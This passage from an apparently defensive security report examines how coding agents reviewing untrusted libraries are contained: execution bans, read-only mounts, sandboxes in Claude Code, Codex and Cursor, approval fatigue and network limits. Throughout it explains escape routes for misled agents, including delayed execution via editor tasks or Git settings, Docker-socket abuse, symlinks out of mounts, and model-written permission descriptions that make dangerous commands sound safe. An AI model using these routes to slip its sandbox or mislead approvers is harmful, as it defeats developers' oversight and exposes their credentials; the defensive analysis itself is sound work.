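Such a filter also cannot make an exception for one trusted program. It detects an attempt to start a program but can't reliably check the program's name, which is stored in the memory of the process making the attempt. To permit only the search program, an operator needs a control that works on file paths. Landlock on Linux and the sandbox profiles that macOS applies to processes can both do this without administrator rights.

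Coding agents already use some of these mechanisms, but mostly for a purpose other than forbidding execution. Plaskett describes how Claude Code, Cursor and Codex use the macOS profiles to confine commands, and says that, by default, Cursor lets the agent run programs inside the workspace without asking. That default is reasonable for a programming tool, but operators cannot assume that an enabled sandbox forbids execution.

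Under a complete kernel ban, a fully misled model cannot start the library's scripts or programs, even if it has found a flaw in the harness's rules. It can still misuse a process already running. A Python process that loads a hostile pickle file runs the attacker's code without starting a program, and a successful attack on a parser runs inside the parser. The process might also use a service outside the restriction to start a program. The kernel ban therefore works best on a small reader that contains no interpreter and cannot contact other services.

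### Three hard cases

Even an agent that only reads usually relies on other programs. The most common example is a search tool, which takes some words and a folder from the model and often starts an ordinary search program. Some search programs can pass each file through a helper first, for example to search inside compressed files, and an argument or a settings file can name the helper. A rule that allows the search program by name does not block the helper. The harness can prevent this by setting all the other arguments itself, ensuring that the search words cannot be parsed as an option, and ignoring any settings from the project. A path-based kernel rule is a good second barrier because it can let the search program start but not its helper.

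Document converters are harder to restrict, because some of them start several other programs to turn a PDF or office file into text. These converters stop working if the kernel forbids them to start programs, but if it allows this, the operator has to know what each program might do with a hostile file. The best choice is a converter that does everything in one process, with macros and other active features switched off and a ban on starting programs. A hostile file could still attack the parser, so the converter needs a sandbox even though it never deliberately runs anything in the document.

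The third case is the harness's own use of Git, which caused the GitSpawn vulnerabilities. Removing the model's shell doesn't prevent these, and neither does a kernel restriction on the model's tools if the harness starts Git outside that restriction. Conversely, Joshi points out that a sandbox that covers only the programs the harness starts doesn't restrict file tools that run inside the harness.

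Joshi would count a Git status query as read-only if it met several conditions, including that no option points Git at another configuration and that the folder contains no disguised repository. ShellPlan goes further and checks the settings of every repository in the folder, including nested ones. It runs Git only if every setting is on a list of harmless ones, which avoids the weakness GitLab found in lists of forbidden settings. If a review does not need the project's history, the harness could avoid calling Git.

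Premise 2 is therefore true only if the policy covers every process that handles the content, including the harness, its hooks and its tool servers. Removing the model's shell and having the kernel block the processes that read the files from starting new programs comes close to that, but a prompt or an ordinary allowlist does not.

### Human approval as an exception

Many harnesses let the user approve a command that the policy would otherwise forbid. This makes the policy much more practical, but protection against that command then depends on whether the user can recognise an attack.

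In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The testers blocked only 6 commands that the automatic classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers had approved.

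Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either told the tool not to ask again about shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Anthropic published these figures to support making its classifier the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with careful review of every command.

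The same data offer some support for a different view, that people pay attention when the question is worth answering. Users approve nearly every request to run a command, but they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. A plan is easier to judge because it describes what the agent intends to do, and the user knows what they wanted. The rejections show that people read plans, but many probably have nothing to do with security, as a user may just prefer another way of fixing the bug. They therefore don't show that users would notice an attack in a plan.

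Joshi points out that the model often writes the description the user sees in a permission request, so a misled model can make a dangerous command sound safe. The harness should show its own warning before that description. It should never treat silence as consent, and it should refuse at once if nobody is there to answer. Joshi also recommends that a standing permission to leave the sandbox cover only the identical command, so that even a small change leads to a new request.

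For the downloaded library, the developer would have to investigate `security.sh` to answer a request to run it. It is better to ask the developer whether this review should run any of the library's code at all. The developer can answer that once, before the agent has read anything the attacker wrote. Answering yes doesn't establish that the code is safe, so it should still run in a sandbox.

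## Read-only mounts: what they protect and what they leave open

An agent that runs nothing during a review can still cause an attacker's code to run afterwards if it can change files that other programs trust. According to Premise 3, a read-only mount prevents this because the agent can't leave code in the content to run later. If the operator sets up the mount correctly, the agent can't add anything to the mounted files, but payloads that were already in them can still run later.

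### Delayed execution

Many sandboxes let an agent write only inside the project folder. But programs outside the sandbox also read that folder, and some of them start other programs specified in its files. In an attack called delayed execution, a misled agent edits one of those files, which the sandbox permits, and the attacker's program later runs with the developer's full privileges.

| What the agent changes | What runs it later | When |
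|---|---|---|
| An editor task | The code editor | The developer opens the folder |
| A hook in the project's agent settings | The harness, in a later session | A set moment, such as the start of the session |
| A Git setting that names a command | Git | The developer or the editor runs an ordinary Git command |
| The interpreter in a project's Python environment | The editor's Python support | The editor looks for available environments |

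In the Pillar Security report *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe how they got past the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe.

A defender could try to protect only the dangerous files. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes an experimental system that refuses all writes to a project's `.git` folder and asks for approval before an agent writes to files that other tools execute. Folder names are a poor basis for such rules, because Git accepts a folder of any name as a repository if it contains the right files, and editors recognise Python environments in the same way. Commey therefore wrote rules for the files inside those folders. The rules ignore capitalisation because macOS,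 by default, treats names that differ only in capitalisation as the same file. Whoever maintains these rules has to know about every program that might read the project.

A read-only mount of the whole project needs no such list. An operator can also mount only the most important part of the project read-only. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, mounts the version-control history read-only whenever it runs an agent's code, so that the code cannot rewrite earlier commits.

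### What the kernel refuses

Suppose the developer attaches the downloaded library at `/review` with a read-only mount, and a fully misled agent tries to add a task to the editor settings there. When the agent's program tries to open the settings file for writing, the kernel follows the path to the file, finds that the mount is read-only and returns an error. The result is the same whether the program is a text editor, a Python script or something the agent wrote a moment earlier. The kernel also blocks attempts to create, rename or delete files through that mount.

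File permissions are weaker protection than a read-only mount. The agent normally runs under the developer's user ID, and a file's owner can change its permissions, so the agent can often remove a file's write protection. On a read-only mount, the kernel blocks permission changes as well as writes.

An instruction not to edit the files is weaker still. Zhong, Liao and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026 (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). In 56 reports, the model did not follow an instruction it had received, and in 28 of those the instruction had dropped out of the model's context during a long session. In 77 reports, a rule in the harness covered its own file tools but not the shell, so an agent that could not edit a file with those tools could still edit it through the shell. People report failures more often than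 uneventful sessions, so the reports show ways these protections fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

A bind mount attaches an existing folder at a second place in the file tree, so an operator can give the agent a read-only view while the developer keeps a writable one. According to the Linux manual, the read-only flag can apply to a single mount or to the underlying filesystem, and files are writable only if neither has it. Programmers who build their own sandbox with the older `mount` system call need a second call to make a bind mount read-only, because the kernel ignores the flag in the call that creates the mount. The kernel rejects the second call if a program still has a file on the mount open for writing.

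Containers use the same mechanism. Each container normally has its own set of mounts, so an operator can attach the library read-only inside the container without affecting the developer's access outside it. Docker's *Bind mounts* warns that such mounts are writable by default. The operator has to add the word `readonly`, as in this command, where `reviewer` stands for the container image:

```
docker run --mount type=bind,src=/home/dev/library,dst=/review,readonly reviewer
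```

### Nested mounts, second paths and remounting

A folder can contain other mounts, such as a network drive or a USB stick, and each has its own read-only flag. Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, long applied the flag only to the outermost mount. For example, if a read-only folder `/mnt` contained a network drive, the container could not write to `/mnt` itself but could still write to the drive (Kubernetes, 2024).

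Version 5.12 of the Linux kernel added a way to set the read-only flag on a whole tree of mounts at once. Kubernetes introduced an option that uses it, but leaves the option off by default so that existing installations keep working. Docker tries to protect nested mounts automatically, but on an older kernel it leaves them writable without reporting an error. Setting `bind-recursive=readonly` makes Docker report an error in that case, which is better for untrusted content because otherwise nobody may notice that part of the tree is unprotected.

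A downloaded library cannot contain a mount, because mounts are set up on the machine rather than stored in the library's files. The problem is more likely when a developer mounts a whole home folder or shared workspace for an agent to search.

The second possible weakness is another path to the same files. One of Docker's examples attaches a folder to a container twice, writable at `/app` and read-only at `/app2`. A file created in `/app` immediately appears in `/app2`. The read-only mount only blocks changes made through its own path, so an agent that can reach the writable path can change everything it sees at the read-only one. The writable path may also be outside the container, for example if a tool server or the harness's own file editor runs on the host and uses the original folder.

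The protection also depends on who can change the mount. Remounting a folder as writable requires an administrative privilege called CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Some sandboxes give a process this privilege, but only within its own restricted environment, called a user namespace. According to the Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, the kernel then locks the read-only flags the process inherits. In the page's example, such a process tries to make a read-only folder writable, and the kernel denies permission.

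Such a process can still mount a different folder over the read-only one. This does not change the original files, but it hides them from programs in the same environment, which could lead an agent to review the wrong files. If a container holds the privilege in the host's own user namespace, the kernel does not lock its mounts, and a program inside may be able to make them writable. An agent's container should not have that privilege.

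A read-only setting can also fail without warning. According to Docker's documentation, Docker ignores the short option `:ro` for services, which are containers it manages as a group. The most reliable check is to start the container and try to create a file in the mounted folder and in each mount beneath it.

### What a read-only mount leaves open

A read-only mount prevents changes to the mounted files, but the agent can still run a malicious script that was already among them. The Linux man-pages' *mount_setattr(2)* includes an example of a read-only mount whose programs can run. Adding `noexec` blocks only some of this execution.

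A read-only mount also doesn't stop programs from automatically running code specified in existing configuration. The GitSpawn attacks needed Git only to read a setting that came with the folder. An editor task that came with the library is just as dangerous after the review if the developer opens the folder in an editor and trusts it. The mount ensures that the agent did not add the task, but someone still has to check whether the library's author did.

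An agent can still read any secrets in a folder mounted read-only and, if it has network access, send them out. Leaks of secrets made up 17 percent of the 207 confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined. A developer can restore an overwritten file from a backup but has to replace a leaked key.

Finally, the agent may be able to write somewhere else. In the same set of reports, 42 percent involved harm outside the project folder, though many of these were accidents, not attacks. For example, a misled agent could add malicious code to the file of commands that a shell runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The code would run the next time the developer opened one, even if the agent never touched the library. To prevent delayed execution, the operator has to ensure that no program outside the sandbox will act on anything the agent can write.

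### A link that points out of the tree

A symbolic link is a small file that contains the path of another file, and when a program opens the link, the kernel goes to that path. Suppose the library contains a link called `notes.txt` that leads to a settings file in the developer's home folder. If the agent writes to `/review/notes.txt`, the kernel follows the link to the settings file, which is on a different mount. If that mount is writable and the agent has permission to change the file, the write succeeds. The read-only flag on `/review` protects the link but not the file it leads to.

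The consequences depend on what else the agent can reach. In a container that holds only the library and some system software, the path leads to the container's own home folder, which contains none of the developer's settings, but on the developer's ordinary system it leads to the real file. Reading works the same way, so an agent that opens what appears to be documentation may be reading a private key.

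An approval step may not help. Commey cites a disclosure about six coding assistants whose approval requests showed only the name of a link, while the assistants wrote to the file it pointed to in the user's home folder.

Since version 5.10, Linux has had a mount option that stops the kernel from following symbolic links on a mount. The agent can still see where each link points, which is enough for a review. But a project that relies on links for its own files may not build with this option.

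The option has no effect on hard links, because a hard link is a second name for the same file and gives the kernel nothing to follow. If the file's other name is on a writable path, a program can change the file there. Commey's system cannot tell what the other names are, so it asks for approval before the agent reads any file with more than one name. Copying the library onto a separate filesystem before mounting it is simpler, because a hard link cannot connect two filesystems.

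### A service socket on a read-only mount

Programs often communicate with a background service through a socket, which appears in the file tree as a special file. Docker's service usually accepts commands this way. An operator might mount Docker's socket read-only in an agent's container, expecting the agent to be able to list the running containers but not change anything.

Mounting a service's socket read-only does not stop an agent from sending commands to the service. The read-only flag prevents a program from deleting or replacing the socket file, but a command sent through the socket does not alter anything on the mount, so the kernel has no write to refuse. The service carries out the command with its own privileges, which may be much greater than the agent's. Docker's service, for example, can start another container with a folder from the host attached, and that folder is writable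 by default. An agent that can send commands to the service could therefore have it change the same files that the agent can only read.

Cohen and colleagues describe a privileged local service as a second execution environment, which explains why restrictions on the agent's own process do not apply to it. The operator should leave sockets for such services out of the agent's environment. If the agent needs something from a service, an intermediary can accept a few specific requests and refuse the rest. Commey's design uses such an intermediary, a broker that checks every request. The agent's process may connect only to the broker's socket, and the sandbox treats permission to connect as separate from permission to read or write files.

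### Doing work that needs writes

An agent can review a library without changing it, but it usually has to write files to build or repair one. The simplest arrangement is to keep the source on a read-only mount and send the build output to a temporary folder that the operator later deletes. This works if the build tool can write to a separate folder, but some tools only write next to the source, and tests often create files there too. The operator also has to treat the temporary folder as untrusted, since a hostile build script can put anything in it. If the build runs programs it has just compiled, that folder cannot be mounted with `noexec`.

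If a tool must write into the source tree, a copy-on-write layer can make a read-only tree appear writable. The system reads each file from the original until a program tries to change it, then copies the file to a separate layer and makes the change there. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for code that agents run, implements this by intercepting file requests. When the program ends, the operator can apply the captured changes to the original, discard them or keep them for later.

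Layers are also useful when an agent tries several solutions at once. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang, 2026) presents BranchFS, a filesystem that gives each attempt its own layer and applies the successful attempt's changes in a single step. Creating a layer takes less than 350 microseconds, regardless of the project's size. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) contrasts its copy-on-write file tree with the Git worktrees that coding agents usually use, which duplicate every file, even those the agent won't change.

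Copying the whole project takes more space but needs no special filesystem. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes Ark, a research prototype that copies the user's project into a temporary folder and reads, tests and edits it only there. Ark never changes the original, and it asks the user to approve each change even to the copy.

With a layer or a copy, the risk of delayed execution returns when the developer applies the changes to the real project, because a malicious editor task will be applied too unless somebody notices it. Reviewing changed files is easier than reviewing commands, because the list of changed files also includes those changed by scripts deep inside a build. A developer could reasonably refuse any change to editor, hook or Git settings unless the task called for one. It is also safer to inspect the changes in a plain viewer, since opening the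 modified copy as a trusted project in an ordinary editor could run the malicious task.

### YoloFS: staging every change

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that applies the idea of a writable layer to the whole machine, including the developer's home folder as well as the project. YoloFS holds every change in a staging area until the user commits or discards it. After each command, the agent receives a summary of the files created, changed or deleted, and it can restore an earlier state. Nobody can undo a read, so YoloFS checks reads in advance against rules for each path and asks the user when the rules do not determine whether to allow one.

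Zhong and colleagues first tested whether an agent would notice damage that was not apparent from the command it ran. They wrote 11 small projects, each with an ordinary command that had a hidden destructive effect. For example, one formatting command deleted documentation, and one code-checking command deleted source files. In some projects the damage could be seen beforehand in a short script, while in others it was hidden in a compiled program. They asked Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 to run the commands, without suggesting that it look for damage.

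Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before going further. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, but they were still in the staging area, where the user could reject them.

Those three failures are the most relevant to an attack. In one, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original folder. In the other two, an installation script and a configuration repair tool overwrote settings. Claude Code examined the new settings from the installation and called them "safe and expected for a dependency installation". A planted editor task might well pass too, because people expect an installation to change settings. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it does not show whether a user would have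 rejected these changes.

The second test measured how often the user had to step in during routine work. It consisted of 112 tasks, each a single operation such as reading, copying or deleting a file. Some of the files were outside the project or behind symbolic links. An earlier version of the paper gives these results:

| Agent | Tasks completed correctly | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
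| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions for Claude Code without reducing its success rate. Most of the benefit came from work inside the project, where staging removed the need to ask about each change. Codex needed equally few interactions because it asks only when a command has to leave its sandbox. These results come from single operations, so they provide little evidence about sessions in which an agent changes hundreds of files and the user must review them all at the end.

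Staging can be fast. When YoloFS's developers built the Linux kernel and applied a series of changes to it, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary filesystem, except for 3.5 seconds spent committing more than 100,000 files. BranchFS, a competing system, added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug. The comparison comes from BranchFS's competitors, but Wang describes the BranchFS measurements as preliminary.

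YoloFS makes changes to files reversible, but it does not stop programs from running. In the 11 tasks, the harmful commands ran before the agent received any summary of their effects. If one of them had sent a key to an attacker's server, discarding its file changes afterwards would not have undone the theft. YoloFS could have prevented it only if a path rule or the user had blocked access to the key.

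## Sandboxes: limiting what a running payload can reach

Under premise 4, a sandbox limits the damage if the other two controls fail and the library's code runs. How much it limits the damage depends on how hard the sandbox is to escape and what the operator left inside it. The contents usually matter more, because a payload that can read the developer's keys and send them over the internet can steal them without escaping.

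### Three boundaries and what they share with the host

A process sandbox runs a program on the developer's own system while the kernel blocks some of its requests. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework applies a profile of rules to a program and everything it starts. On Linux, sandbox developers have to combine several parts. Bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the file tree and the network, Landlock restricts which files a process can use, and seccomp filters its system calls. In the usual setup for coding agents, the sandboxed program can still read most of the developer's files.

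A container also shares the host's kernel, but its file tree holds only the software in its image and any folders the operator mounts, so the developer's keys are absent unless someone adds them.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. Anthropic says virtual machines provide the strongest separation of the options it compares for Claude Code.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What a payload must defeat to get out |
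|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, installed programs and usually most files | A gap in the rules, or a bug in the sandbox software or the kernel |
| Container | The kernel, and any mounted folders or sockets | A bug in the container software or the kernel, or a privilege or socket the operator should have withheld |
| Virtual machine | The physical hardware, and any folders or services the operator connects | A bug in the software that simulates the hardware, or a connected folder or service |

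Gaps in a sandbox's rules deserve the most attention because exploiting one takes no rare skill. Cohen and colleagues got past four sandboxes, mostly by having the agent write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran. A virtual machine does not prevent this delayed execution if the developer's real project is mounted in it with write access.

Most coding agents use process sandboxes on the developer's own machine. Haugland (2026) explains Cursor's reasons in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*. On a Mac, containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, while virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, including programs the agent had written or altered, and the system would then have trusted those programs as it trusts Cursor. Cursor therefore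 chose Seatbelt, which Apple deprecated in 2016 but Chrome still uses.

Convenience was another reason to sandbox agents, since commands inside the boundary need no approval. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. This is Cursor's own figure, and it measures interruptions, not how well the sandbox contains an attack. In February 2026, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox.

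### How Claude Code, Codex and Cursor sandbox commands

The table combines Plaskett's May 2026 comparison of the three products with later vendor documentation, dated October 2026 for Claude Code, June and July for Codex, and November for Cursor. WSL2 is Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default state | Off | On | On |
| What commands can read | The whole computer, except certain denied folders | The whole disk | The whole disk, including the `~/.ssh` folder of login keys |
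| What commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace and temporary folders | The workspace and temporary folders |
| Network | No host until someone approves it | Off | Only hosts on a list |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock and seccomp |
| Windows | Only inside WSL2 | A native Windows sandbox, or the Linux one in WSL2 | The Linux sandbox inside WSL2 |

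The entries for Claude Code apply once the user turns on the sandbox. Without it, commands run with the developer's full rights, subject to permission rules and any approval classifier.

All three sandboxes restrict writing much more tightly than reading. This makes sense as protection against an agent's mistakes, because a mistaken write can destroy work, while a mistaken read is usually harmless. It is poorly suited to the threat in this report, a payload that may be designed to steal the developer's keys.

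Each vendor also makes some files inside the writable folder read-only, to prevent delayed execution. Anthropic protects Claude Code's own settings, editor settings, shell startup files, and Git's hooks and configuration. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* gives a similar list, but the folders for rules, skills and custom commands stay writable, so a payload could leave instructions there for a later session. OpenAI protects the whole `.git` folder and two folders of agent settings, but its list doesn't include editor settings.

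The products also behave differently when the sandbox cannot start. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, though an operator can set it to exit instead. Under its newer permission profiles, Codex refuses to run a command on a Mac if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy. Refusing is the better default for untrusted code, because a developer who believes the sandbox is on may approve commands more freely.

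A developer can test Claude Code's sandbox by asking Claude to create a file in the home folder, which should fail. Commands that the user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so trying to create the file from there doesn't test it.

### Codex's read-only mode

Codex has a read-only mode that seems well suited to reviewing a stranger's library. Codex recommends it for folders without version control, and may start in it until the user trusts the folder. An operator can select this mode and turn off approval requests, so nobody can grant an exception during an unattended run.

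It is less clear whether this mode forbids execution. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex in this mode can't edit files or run commands without approval. But Codex reads files by running commands such as the one that prints README.md, so at least some commands must be exempt. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which covers a newer system of access profiles, says the read-only profile "keeps local command execution read-only". By that description, a script from the library could run but couldn't change files, which is closer to a read-only mount than to a no-execution policy.

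During a review, the mode would still deny a running payload network access and prevent it from leaving anything on disk. But the operator should treat the mode as a sandbox and set the rule about execution separately.

### What has changed since May 2026

The defaults in Plaskett's comparison are largely unchanged. Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default, and on Windows it still runs only in WSL2. Most of the newer features limit what commands can read, which addresses the main weakness in the table, but users have to turn them on.

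- **Cursor:** since version 3.23, a setting can limit sandboxed commands to reading the workspace, with exceptions for files such as security certificates. Commands then lose access to everything in `~/.ssh` except the list of known servers.
- **Codex:** permission profiles, which were in beta in July, can deny reads for particular files or for the whole disk apart from the tools that commands need.
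- **Claude Code:** the user can block reads outside the working folders, or name individual credentials to hide. Anthropic supplies no standard list of credentials, so anything the user forgets remains readable.

A repository's settings can normally loosen Claude Code's sandbox, for example by naming commands that should run outside it. Since version 2.1.285, Claude Code ignores such settings if the sandbox is "admin-required". Despite the name, an individual developer can put the sandbox in this state by turning off retries outside it when starting the session from the command line.

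Cursor, by contrast, lets a project contain its own `sandbox.json`, which takes priority over the user's file. Cursor combines the two files' lists of extra writable folders and allowed hosts, so under these rules a downloaded library could add entries. A company's administrator can impose a list of hosts that replaces those in both files, but a developer working alone should look for this file before opening a stranger's project.

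### The processes that stay outside

When an agent is described as sandboxed, usually only its shell commands are. In Claude Code, the built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. Anthropic notes that a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop the file-reading tool, and the sandbox's list of allowed hosts doesn't limit the web-fetching tool. An operator who wants to protect a key is better off with a permission rule that denies reading it, because Claude Code applies that rule to both the file-reading tool and the sandbox.

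Claude Code's sandbox also doesn't cover hooks, local tool servers, language servers (which analyse code for the agent) or the command that fills in the status line. These all run with the user's full access. Codex's permission profiles likewise cover only local commands, while tool servers, app connectors and browser tools have their own controls.

Cursor's desktop program is a code editor built on Visual Studio Code. The editor and its extensions run as ordinary programs on the developer's machine and, like the agent, they read the project. Cursor's sandbox for agent commands would not have contained the fake Git program that the Windows version ran, because the editor, not the agent, started it.

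Commands can also run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's users have to exempt some tools that don't work inside it, such as Docker. Anthropic warns against exempting an interpreter or a script in the working folder, because the agent could edit the script and then run it with full access. If a sandboxed command fails, Claude may also ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. A permission rule that already allows the command also approves this retry, so a rule written for convenience can let the command run unsandboxed without another prompt.

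Plaskett found such an escape route in every product reviewed. Models need to know about the escape route, or they keep trying a command that cannot succeed. Haugland describes this problem at Cursor. Its developers solved it by having the harness report which restriction caused a failure and, in some cases, recommend that the agent request more access. This clearly helps with ordinary work, but an attacker can also write a script that fails inside the sandbox so that the harness recommends requesting more access.

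The request may then go to a classifier instead of a person. In one of Cursor's modes, a classifier reviews calls that don't use the sandbox, and Cursor warns that the classifier can allow calls the user would have blocked.

The remedy is to put the whole agent, including its harness and tool servers, inside one boundary. Anthropic says that the command sandbox alone isn't sufficient for fully unattended runs. It recommends a container, a virtual machine or its own sandbox runtime, which applies the same restrictions to an entire program. Docker's sandbox product runs Cursor without approval prompts by default and relies on the outer boundary instead.

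Moving the harness inside the sandbox also puts its credentials for the model provider there, where a payload may be able to steal them. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. It advises using this setup only with trusted repositories.

### Why file limits need network limits

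A payload can use outgoing network traffic, called egress, to fetch more code or send data out. Anthropic argues that limits on file access and egress each fail without the other. With an open network, a misled agent could read a login key and send it to an attacker. With unlimited file access, it could alter something outside the sandbox to gain network access.

In the first case, the payload reads a file and opens a connection, both of which the sandbox allows. The attacker then logs in to the developer's server from another computer, where the sandbox has no effect.

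Blocking the network would have disrupted the 0DIN attack, in which a setup script fetched its final command from a DNS record. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no direct route to the network, so an ordinary DNS lookup by the script would have failed. Claude might then have offered to run the setup outside the sandbox, and a developer who wanted a working project could easily have agreed.

Many tasks need some network access, usually to install packages. Claude Code and Cursor can limit that access to named hosts, and Codex can do the same if the user turns on its network proxy. If a Codex user enables the network without that proxy, commands get unrestricted outbound access.

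A list of allowed hosts doesn't fully control where a program can send data. Anthropic warns that a broad entry such as `github.com` can let data leak, since anyone can open an account there and receive uploads. Claude Code's proxy also normally decides what to allow from the host name a program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list. OpenAI calls its own check on where a host name resolves "best-effort" and recommends stronger controls at a lower layer if hostile DNS is a concern.

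The permission mode can also weaken the network rule. In the mode that skips permission checks, Claude Code allows connections to hosts outside the list unless the user has selected the strict version of the list. Someone who turns on the sandbox to skip the prompts safely could end up with file limits but an open network. In auto mode, the model lists the hosts a command needs and the classifier reviews them.

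### Keeping credentials out of reach

Removing credentials is safer than relying on blocking every way to send them. Claude Code can hide a file or an environment variable from sandboxed commands. If a command has to log in to something, Claude Code can mask the credential instead. The command gets a meaningless placeholder, and the sandbox's proxy replaces it with the real value in requests to approved hosts.

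Masking stops a payload from stealing the credential but not from using it. If the proxy adds a GitHub token to every request to GitHub, a malicious program can make requests there with the developer's rights until it stops running. A token with fewer rights limits what those requests can do.

Cloud versions can keep secrets further from a running payload. Anthropic's cloud sessions run in a virtual machine, and a proxy outside it holds the user's GitHub token and issues credentials with narrower rights. Codex's cloud version provides secrets only during setup and removes them before the agent starts. But it also downloads the project's dependencies during setup, so a malicious install script could run with access to both the secrets and the network.

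### One payload in three settings

To see the effect of these choices, suppose the payload is a script in the library that copies the login keys from the home folder and sends them to the attacker's server. It then adds a line to the shell's startup file so that it runs again, and changes one of the library's build scripts.

In the first setting, the script runs with the developer's ordinary rights. In the second, it runs in Codex's default sandbox, but the developer has allowed network access to any host. In the third, it runs in a disposable virtual machine with a copy of the library and some standard software, but no credentials or network access. The results follow from how each setting works.

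| What the script tries | Developer's rights | Sandbox with network access | Disposable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the login keys | Succeeds | Succeeds | Finds none |
| Send them to the attacker | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Change the shell's startup file | Succeeds | Fails | Changes a file that the developer will delete with the machine |
| Change a build script | Succeeds | Succeeds | Changes only the copy |
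| **What the attacker obtains** | The keys and a program that keeps running on the developer's machine | The keys and a build script that the developer may later run outside the sandbox | Nothing of the developer's |

The sandbox in the middle column works as designed, but the attacker still gets the keys. The sandbox does make cleanup easier, because the developer can replace the keys and discard the project without wondering what else on the computer has changed.

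If the developer had left Codex's network access off, the script could have read the keys but not sent them out directly. It could still have printed them, which would have put them in the agent's transcript and sent them to the model's provider. A misled model might then have passed them to a tool outside the sandbox. The script could also have written them into a project file that the developer later published. Denying the script access to the keys would have prevented both leaks.

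The payload still controls what the agent sees in the disposable machine. It can fake the test results, and the agent may then report that the library is sound.

The third setting is also difficult in practice because an agent has to contact its model, which normally requires a network connection and an account. The developer can run the harness elsewhere and send only the commands to the disposable machine. Or the developer can run everything in the machine, allow connections only to the model's provider, and have a proxy outside the machine add the account key. The second option is nearly as good, but it leaves one connection open and lets a payload use the account while the payload runs.

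### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute doubts that sandboxing would be enough to stop attacks like Friendly Fire, because sandboxes are themselves software with vulnerabilities. It argues that an attacker whose program is already running inside a sandbox can identify the sandbox and use a flaw in it to escape. The institute cites two published flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, CVE-2026-39861 and CVE-2026-25725, and says that similar flaws could let a program run code outside the sandbox, for example by writing to configuration files.

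The paper advises organisations with safety-critical operations to keep untrusted data away from agents that can run code or have access to a security-critical environment. Its evidence about escapes all comes from other people's findings, and the work of Cohen and colleagues supports the general point.

Vendors present sandboxes as only a partial defense, despite what this objection might suggest. Anthropic states that isolation "reduces the impact of a breach, but it does not eliminate risk". OpenAI combines the sandbox with approvals, network policies and logs in its own use of Codex. On this view, a sandbox is worth having if it reduces the harm after other controls fail, even if some attackers can defeat it. It adds a step for attackers, who need a suitable flaw to escape it. Updates close known flaws, but developers who delay them stay exposed.

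This reply works best if the controls fail independently, which they often don't in the coding agents described here. The same harness applies the permission rules, starts the sandbox and handles requests to leave it, so one bad setting or careless approval can remove more than one layer. A separate machine that the operator sets up in advance is better in this respect, because neither the model nor the project's files can switch it off.

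The flaws AI Now cites are in one vendor's process sandbox, so they are little evidence of how often a payload could escape from a virtual machine. But they show that a developer should be wary of keeping valuable credentials on a machine where only a process sandbox separates them from hostile code.

AI Now is right about systems where a single escape would be intolerable. A computer that controls industrial equipment or signs software updates should not run a stranger's code in any sandbox. The same applies to a service like CodeRabbit's, where one machine held keys to a million repositories. Organisations that run such systems can have an agent read the code without running it, or test it on a machine with no connection to the critical system. They should also heed AI Now's warning about using an agent's output for safety-critical decisions, since no sandbox prevents an agent from giving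 a false report.

For ordinary development, the vendors have the better argument. Developers who want to use a library will eventually install it and run its tests, with or without an agent, and without a sandbox many would do so with their full permissions. Even a process sandbox is a large improvement if it hides the credentials and blocks the network. For code from a stranger, a disposable machine is worth the extra trouble because it contains nothing to steal and is much harder to escape than a process sandbox.

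## The controls compared in one experiment

Most studies of these controls test one at a time, and when two studies use different attacks, their results can't show which control works better. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access-control designs on a shared benchmark. Commey's October 2026 preprint, *Names Are Not Objects*, is an exception. Commey ran the same 74 attacks against an agent in four setups: direct access to the machine, an allowlist, an allowlist with a command sandbox, and Commey's own experimental system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC).

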